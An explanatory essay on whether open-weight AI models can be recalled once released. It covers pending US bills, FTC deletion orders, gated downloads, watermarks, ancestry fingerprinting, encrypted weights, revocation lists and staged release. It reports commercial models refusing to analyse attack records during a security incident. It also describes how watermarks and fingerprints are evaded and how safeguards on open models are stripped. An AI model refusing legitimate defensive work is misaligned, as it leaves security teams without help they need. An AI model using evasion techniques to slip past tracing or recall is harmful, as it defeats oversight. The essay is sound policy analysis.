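On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three main US proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Checks before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organizations assess models, with no binding federal safety standards | The government can block dangerous models |
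| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations assess models, and developers need approval to release them | The government can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators test models inside companies against government standards | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order to halt |

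A power to refuse a release is useless once the weights are out. The emergency orders are the closest thing to a recall power. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, since revised, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The July text, as given in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that makes sexual images of real people, or writes scam messages, would be very unlikely to meet that threshold however far it spread.

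If a hosted model did qualify, an order could take it offline within hours. If the weights were open, the developer could take down its own files and close any hosted version, but neither BillTrack50's summary nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a duty on people who already have copies. The July definitions suggest there wasn't one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later substantial modification. Someone who only stores or shares the file probably falls outside that definition because they haven't trained a model.

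The size threshold would also exempt smaller models, some of which people already use to do serious harm. In a 2024 report on the government's options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that people were making child sexual abuse images with models well below the size the report covered.

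The SAFE AI Act would make the emergency orders available almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start after 18 months. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability can't retrieve a published file, but it gives developers a reason to be careful before publishing one. The rule alone wouldn't cover a fraudster who used the model as intended.

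### Deletion orders against named companies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has already made companies destroy models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete the resulting models and algorithms.

The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, went further. It required the drugstore company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters or troublemakers.

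These orders work because the FTC knows who has the model. It can name the company, demand proof of compliance and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. The company may secretly keep a copy, but it has a lot to lose if an employee reports it. The third parties are also easier to find than the users of a downloaded file, since they dealt with the company.

If the FTC gave the same order to the publisher of an open-weight model, the publisher would delete its own copies, but other copies would remain because the people who had downloaded them wouldn't be parties to the case. The FTC could bring separate cases against large businesses that used the model unlawfully. That might be practical for ten businesses, but not for ten thousand anonymous users. The FTC also orders deletion in response to a violation of the law, often involving the data used to build a model, and a publisher could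 release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

### Developers abroad

Many of the most popular open-weight models come from companies that neither EU nor US regulators can easily control. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, more than models from any other country.

On paper, regulators have jurisdiction over foreign developers. The European Commission applies the AI Act's model rules to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The rules also cover free models supplied as part of a commercial activity. A foreign provider can appoint an authorized representative in the EU, which gives the Commission a contact there. In the US, the July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers in "interstate or foreign commerce."

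Enforcement is harder. If a Chinese company with no European assets ignored a recall request, the Commission could fine it but might never collect the money. A car maker in the same position would also lose its European sales, which usually matter far more than the fine. A company that gives its weights away may have few European sales to lose, and anyone in Europe can still get the model from someone else. The threat of losing sales works better against a developer that also sells hosted access in Europe or hopes to.

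Governments can instead act on users within their own borders. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

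These limits on use share some strengths with CISA's order to remove unsupported routers. The government knows its contractors, can inspect their work and can refuse to pay them. It doesn't need the developer's cooperation or a list of everyone who downloaded the file. But a ban on using a model in federal contract work wouldn't stop a criminal, or a company with no federal contracts, from running it.

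The warning about years of removal work is plausible for companies that have built products around a model, since they would have to choose a replacement, adapt their software and test it again. It's also a reason to act early, because asking a contractor which model it plans to use costs much less than making it rebuild a finished system.

### The argument for stricter checks before release

If regulators can't correct a mistake after release, they have more reason to look for it beforehand. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a model, *p* the chance that it turns out to be dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do if nobody intervened, and *d* the share of that harm that action after release would prevent. On a simple weighing of costs and benefits, the release is worthwhile if

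$$B > p(1-d)H$$

Suppose *H* is 100 times *B*. If the developer hosts the model and could prevent 90% of the harm by changing it or shutting it down, it can accept a *p* of up to 10%. If the weights are open and a takedown would prevent only 20% of the harm, *p* has to be below 1.25%. The developer of the open model therefore needs to be much more confident that the model is safe, even if the two models are equally capable.

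In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory government testing of all models, open or closed, above a certain level of capability before release, but opposed a ban on open weights (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). He thinks testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it would gain commercially if the rules held back free competitors.

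Testing will also miss some problems, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. The NTIA described a staged release, in which the developer gradually widens access and watches for problems before publishing the weights. Until the weights are published, the developer can still reverse a mistake. A hosted trial would probably expose accidental faults. It would reveal less about misuse, because people can remove an open model's safeguards, so testers would have to try removing them before release.

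### Replies from supporters of open weights

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, accepts that release is effectively irreversible and calls this the strongest argument for restrictions. But in *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Buytaert wants extraordinary evidence before a government blocks a model. The evidence would have to show clearly that releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with other available tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had met this standard, but expected that one eventually would.

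Both parts of the test affect the calculation above, because *H* should include only the harm that the release adds. If a similar model is already available from China, blocking an American one may prevent very little harm. The NTIA likewise argued in 2024 that if other capable countries don't restrict weights, the risks will persist whatever the US does. This is a strong objection to blocking a model that only matches existing ones, but a much weaker one for the first open model with a dangerous new ability, where even a delay of some months might give defenders time to prepare.

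The demand for clear evidence is harder to defend, because some of the best evidence about a product comes from people using it, and by then a government can no longer prevent an open release. Buytaert once wanted something like an FDA for software but now prefers the example of cars, whose makers certify their own compliance with safety standards. That system is tolerable partly because a regulator can order a recall when a maker gets it wrong, but a regulator can't effectively recall published weights.

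Like Amodei, Buytaert would still make developers responsible for testing their models. They differ mainly over what should happen when the results are worrying but uncertain.

An industry letter of July 24, 2026 urged the US government not to ban open-weight models. It followed the break-in at Hugging Face and a report by Axios that the Trump administration was considering a ban on top Chinese models. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter, OpenAI and Google signed later, and Buytaert counts over 230 signatories. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models, though that doesn't make them wrong. Their argument is stronger against a ban than against a testing requirement, because a government could require testing and still leave most open models available.

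The break-in also showed how open weights can help. According to Stan, Hugging Face needed to analyze more than 17,000 records of the attack, but commercial US models rejected the requests because the records contained working attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A hosted model with better access rules for security teams could also have worked, but Hugging Face would then have depended on another company's permission in an emergency.

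The NTIA listed wider benefits, including independent safety research, more transparency and lower costs for small businesses. These raise *B*. If openness tripled the benefit in the example above, the acceptable chance of danger would rise from 1.25% to 3.75%, still well below the 10% for the hosted model. With a larger benefit or a smaller added harm, the acceptable chance for the open release could exceed that for the hosted model.

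In the US, orders not to publish weights also face a constitutional objection. Some commenters told the NTIA that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, as some courts have held for software code. Others disagree, and the NTIA didn't settle the question. A developer facing such an order would have good reason to raise the objection in court.

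## Could released weights be made traceable or revocable?

Developers could release models in ways that make some parts of a recall possible. Registration and ancestry tests can help find copies of ordinary open weights but can't disable them. Encryption and locked hardware could let developers disable copies, but only if every user needed the developer's permission to run the model, and the weights would then no longer be open in the usual sense.

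### Gated downloads

The closest thing to a vehicle register is a gated download. On Hugging Face, a publisher can turn on access requests for a model, which are off by default. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then agree to share their username and email address with the publisher before downloading the files. The publisher can also ask for other information, and can grant access only to individuals, not to whole organizations.

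If the model later proves faulty, the publisher can email everyone on the list. This should work better than the registration cards that come with cribs, because nobody can get the file from that page without registering. But an email address doesn't prove who someone is, and one registration can cover many machines. In the instructions for the Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalog of models for Dell computers, users supply a Hugging Face access token so their software can download gated weights when it starts. A company could run the model on hundreds of servers with one employee's token. If that employee leaves, the recall notice may go to an inbox that nobody reads.

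The list also omits people who download the model from a re-upload. Suppose 10,000 people register and download a model, one of them posts it on an ungated page, and 5,000 others download it there. The publisher can contact only two-thirds of the 15,000 holders, and that share falls with each download from the second page. A license could require anyone who re-uploads the model to gate it too, but Tse and colleagues report that re-uploaded derivatives don't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.

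Gating also has a drawback for honest users, since a journalist or a hospital may not want a developer, possibly a foreign one, to know which models they use. Publishers could instead invite users to sign up for safety notices but let anyone download the weights. That would reach fewer people, but the people most likely to sign up are also the most likely to act on a warning about an accidental fault.

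### Watermarks

A register of people doesn't help with a re-uploaded file, so a recall also needs a way to recognize the file itself. A hash identifies the file only until someone alters the weights. A watermark is a hidden mark that the developer adds before release, for example by adjusting the weights in a secret pattern or training the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt.

Casper and colleagues note that a watermark can identify a model or a single copy of it. In principle, a publisher could mark each registered user's copy differently and trace a re-upload to the person who leaked it, much as a VIN identifies one car. But every copy would then have its own hash, so platforms and users would lose the simplest way to check for a recalled file.

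The larger problem is that altering a model can make its marks undetectable. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which this could happen to watermarks meant to appear in a model's output after people compressed, merged, pruned or further trained the model. Some marks in the weights themselves are more durable, but they remain vulnerable to combined alterations and to distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an old one's output.

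### An ancestry test, step by step

Ancestry tests, also called fingerprinting, look for features a model already has. They need no preparation before release, so they also work on models already in circulation.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents TrFP, a recent test designed for language models. A language model is a stack of layers, and as a prompt passes through it, each layer takes in a long list of numbers and puts out an altered list. Models trained separately can produce similar lists, which caused errors in several earlier tests. TrFP instead measures how much each layer changes the list.

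Write *h₀* for the list before the first layer and *h₁*, *h₂* and so on for the lists after each layer. For every layer, TrFP calculates three numbers:

$$\rho_l = \frac{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}{\|h_l\|} \qquad \delta_l = \rho_l-\rho_{l-1} \qquad e_l = \|h_{l+1}-h_0\|$$

The double bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. ρ is the size of a layer's change relative to its input, δ is the difference between this ρ and the previous layer's ρ (set to zero for the first layer), and *e* is the total distance from the start.

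In a toy example, a list of two numbers starts as (3, 4), becomes (6, 8) after one layer and (6, 13) after two. The starting list and the first layer's change both have length 5, so ρ is 1. The second layer's change also has length 5, but its input has length 10, so ρ is 0.5 and δ is −0.5. The total change is (3, 9), so *e* is about 9.5.

TrFP does this at every layer for 200 secret prompts. It subtracts the average across prompts, puts the three measures on a common scale and compares the results for two models. The highest possible score is 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as evidence of shared ancestry. Because the test uses only lengths, nobody can evade it by shuffling the order of the numbers inside a model, which is easy to do and leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The fingerprint of a model with 7 billion weights is less than a tenth of a megabyte, so a platform could easily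 store one for every recalled model.

Tang and colleagues tried the test on 56 models from seven families. It classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly, with average scores of 0.887 and 0.248. They also tested altered models against their originals:

| Alteration | Models tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Six derivatives of Llama 2 7B, the longest trained on another 700 billion tokens (word fragments) | 0.9996 |
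| Pruning (cutting out parts of the model) | Six derivatives of Llama 2 7B, cut to 2.7 or 1.3 billion weights | 0.912 |
| Compression to fewer digits | Three models | 0.880 |
| Merging | One merged model against each of its three parents | 0.806 |

One of the pruning scores looks suspicious because a pruned model's score rose from 0.91 to 0.9996 after a little more training, although the training didn't restore the missing parts. Without that score, the pruning average is about 0.895, still well above the threshold.

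### How far can a platform rely on ancestry tests?

A perfect score on 672 unrelated pairs is less reassuring when a platform has hundreds of thousands of models to check. Even if the pairs were independent, a test with a false-match rate of about 0.4% could still judge all 672 correctly. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 of the roughly 450,000 language models on Hugging Face in early 2025. The uncertainty is greater because the 672 pairs came from only seven families.

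The margin between a modified copy and a different model can also be thin. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models by the overlap between sets of tokens. A model compressed to four bits per weight scored between 0.82 and 0.85 against its original, while the most similar pair of different models scored 0.81. That gap could disappear with a slightly different collection of models.

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their scanner, modelDNA, reports a match only at an estimated probability of at least 90%. This rule is sensible for recalls too. A platform could test a matching model and delete it only if it had the fault.

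Their scanner also helps with merged models, which may inherit a fault from one of several parents. A typical merge combines its parents in roughly the same proportions throughout its weights, so the scanner can estimate those proportions from a sample. The maker of one merged model had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the scanner recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, it did not certify the model as a merge because two of the parents were so similar. The scanner also needs a list of candidate parents, and the proportions don't show whether the fault survived the merge.

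The number of models on a platform is a smaller obstacle for a recall than for general research. Casper and colleagues note that charting the ancestry of every model on a platform would take millions of comparisons. A recall only requires comparing each stored model with the recalled one. At two minutes per comparison, roughly the time modelDNA takes to sample a model with 7 billion weights, checking 450,000 models would take one computer about 625 days, or 100 computers less than a week.

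Another problem is that TrFP resists evasion only while its prompts stay secret. Tang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how the test worked and trained a model to evade it. The model's score fell almost to −1, the lowest possible, on prompts the attacker had chosen, but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret prompts. A recall notice should let people check their own copies, but they couldn't run this test without the prompts, so the owner or a trusted laboratory would have to run it for them.

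A test that uses only the weights avoids this conflict. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) perfectly separated altered copies from independent models, and the test's score didn't change when the researchers disguised a copy without affecting its behavior. But the main experiments used small models such as GPT-2, from 2019, and the method compares only models with compatible structures.

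Weight-based tests also miss distilled models, because a distilled model imitates the original's answers without inheriting its weights. It may still have learned the dangerous ability. A recall based on shared weights would therefore miss it, but a direct test for that ability might detect it.

Identifying a copy doesn't disable it. A serial number on a drug package is useful because a pharmacist can take the package off the shelf. Similarly, an ancestry test helps a hosting platform find and delete renamed copies, such as the "Test model" uploads from the Civitai archive, even after someone has altered them. On a private computer, only the owner can run the test or act on the result.

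### Encrypted weights and locked hardware

An off switch requires the publisher to keep something that the model needs in order to run. Tse and colleagues describe encrypting the weights and managing the keys inside the graphics chips that run AI models. Such a system might work like this:

1. The publisher encrypts the weights, so the downloaded file is useless without a key.
2. When a user starts the model, a secure chip in the computer proves to the publisher's server that it is genuine.
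3. If the publisher hasn't recalled the model, the server sends a key that only this chip can use.
4. The chip decrypts the weights internally, without letting the user copy them.

After a recall, the server stops issuing keys. Keys that expire would let people work offline for a while but would also delay the recall. If keys last 30 days and users renew them at evenly spread times, a recalled model will keep running for 15 more days on average and 30 at most.

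Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could make a model revocable without secure chips. The publisher would release an encrypted model and keep the sole ability to encrypt users' prompts for it. To recall the model, the publisher would refuse to encrypt any more prompts. Casper and colleagues report that, in practice, existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has well over a thousand times as many.

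A third option is to split the model, with most layers on the user's computer and the rest on the publisher's server. The computer has to contact the server for every token, which slows the model down. The split also works only if the publisher's layers stay secret, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model. Casper and colleagues say it isn't well understood how much harder reconstruction becomes as models grow or publishers hold back more layers.

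None of these methods is ready for the most capable models. Tse and colleagues call encryption and key management promising in concept but say nobody has demonstrated them at that scale. Casper and colleagues doubt that locked hardware or homomorphic encryption would help outside niche uses, partly because smaller developers may be unable to afford the specialized equipment. The protection would also have to work almost everywhere, because if one person extracted the decrypted weights and posted them, everyone else could run the model without a key.

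Even a perfect lock would change what users receive. Casper and colleagues note that a locked, encrypted or split model isn't "open-weight" in the traditional sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. Researchers might be unable to examine or alter it, and the publisher could see when each user asked for a key. If the publisher went bankrupt and its server closed, every honest user's copy would stop working. Amazon had similar control over Kindles and used it to delete copies of Orwell's books that customers had paid for. A hospital that chose open weights to avoid depending on an outside company would still depend on one if the model were locked.

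### Revocation lists

A less restrictive option would leave the weights open and add an update channel to the programs that run them. A publisher could post a signed notice containing the hashes of a faulty model's files, the reason for the recall and a link to the corrected version. Before loading a model, the program would hash its files and check them against these notices. If it found a match, it could warn the user or refuse to load the model.

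The program could download the whole list and check models against it locally, so nobody else would learn which models the user has. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a list of a million hashes would take up only 32 megabytes.

But many people could ignore the list. Someone who stays offline won't receive new entries, and someone with an old version of the program may not have the check. If the program's code is public, anyone can remove it. Any change to the weights, even a harmless one, would also change the hash and defeat the check, so each compressed version would need its own entry.

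A revocation list would therefore do almost nothing to prevent fraud, but it could be very useful for accidents. A small business whose customer service software contains a faulty model would see a warning the next time the software started, even if nobody there had ever heard of the model. The business would then know that a correction existed, though it would still have to install it.

If programs refused to run models on a revocation list, an official or a hacker who controlled the list could disable a lawful model. The Python package registry offers a reasonable precedent for limiting that power, because publishers can "yank" their own releases but users can still choose to install them. A model list could similarly let publishers revoke only their own models and let users override warnings.

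### Cloud and inference companies

Many people who use large open-weight models don't have the files. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, which is far more than an ordinary home computer has. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, offers hosted access as well as instructions for running it on one's own machines. Companies that sell hosted access are called inference companies.

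If an inference company stops serving a recalled version, all of its customers lose it at once, as ChatGPT users did when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. The company can also switch them to a corrected model. Tse and colleagues consider hosting platforms and the companies that deploy models the main remaining points of control after a release.

But these companies would have to cooperate, and OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft had deleted it. A license could require them to cooperate. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3's license already requires organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion to have a security review before offering the model as a service. A similar clause could require hosts of any size to stop serving a version within days of a recall. The publisher would know which companies the clause applied to because they advertise the models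 they serve.

Cloud companies that only rent out computers let customers choose which files to load, and may not know what those files are. Checking would mean inspecting customers' private data, which could include medical records or trade secrets. A more proportionate approach would be to act on specific evidence, such as a court order or a report that a customer's public website is running a recalled model.

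There is no reliable figure for how much use of open-weight models passes through these companies. Each one can count its own traffic, but use on private computers leaves no public record. The importance of that figure is easier to show. Let *h* be the share of a model's use that goes through inference companies, *k* the share of that use at companies that comply with a recall, and *m* the share of the affected use that then moves elsewhere. The recall stops a share

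$$R = h \times k \times (1-m)$$

Suppose that 70% of a very large model's use is hosted, companies responsible for 90% of that use comply with a recall, and 30% of the affected use moves elsewhere. The recall would stop about 44% of all use. For a small model, hosted use might be only 20%, and 60% of the affected use might move because customers can easily run the model themselves. With the same compliance, the recall would stop about 7% of all use.

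Compression moves large models toward the second case. A model with 120 billion weights needs 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight but only 60 at half a byte. The compressed version of Mistral-7B fits on many laptops. Pruning and distillation can also produce smaller models, though these usually lose some ability. Control through inference companies also weakens as better hardware becomes affordable, and it never covered groups that could buy their own hardware.

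### Staged release

A staged release is the most dependable way to keep a recall possible, because the developer can change the model for everyone until it publishes the weights.

Cornelißen reports that Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 when it announced the model on August 14, 2026, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting such flaws, compared with 24.4 for the previous version. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and wider access through Z.ai's servers followed. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, after what IT之家 describes as two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

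Staged release seems to be uncommon, or at least rarely disclosed. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for 16 widely used open-weight models and model families, including Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.5, and found no mention of staged release as a safety measure, or of watermarks or other ways of tracing copies.

Two weeks is a short time to find problems. Suppose that serious faults come to light at random after an average of eight weeks of use. The share that would emerge within *t* weeks is then

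$$1-e^{-t/8}$$

That comes to 22% after two weeks, 63% after eight and 96% after 26. A fault that only a few specialists could trigger might take much longer to find. Security partners can find faults sooner by looking for them deliberately, and can use the time to repair flaws they find in other software by using the model.

The type of access matters as well as its length. Hugging Face lists early access to research models as a common use of gated downloads, but testers who download the files could leak them. If testers use the model only on the developer's servers, they have no files to leak. Some tests, such as trying to remove the safeguards through further training, require closer access, which the developer could give selected testers on computers it controls.

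Delay hurts people with good uses for the model, including security staff who want to examine their own systems without sending confidential code to another company. Still, for a model with a dangerous new ability, a wait of several months with hosted access would be a small sacrifice, since most legitimate users could work with the model in the meantime. GLM-5.3's delay was much shorter, and by early October Hugging Face was removing the derivative marketed for cyberattacks.
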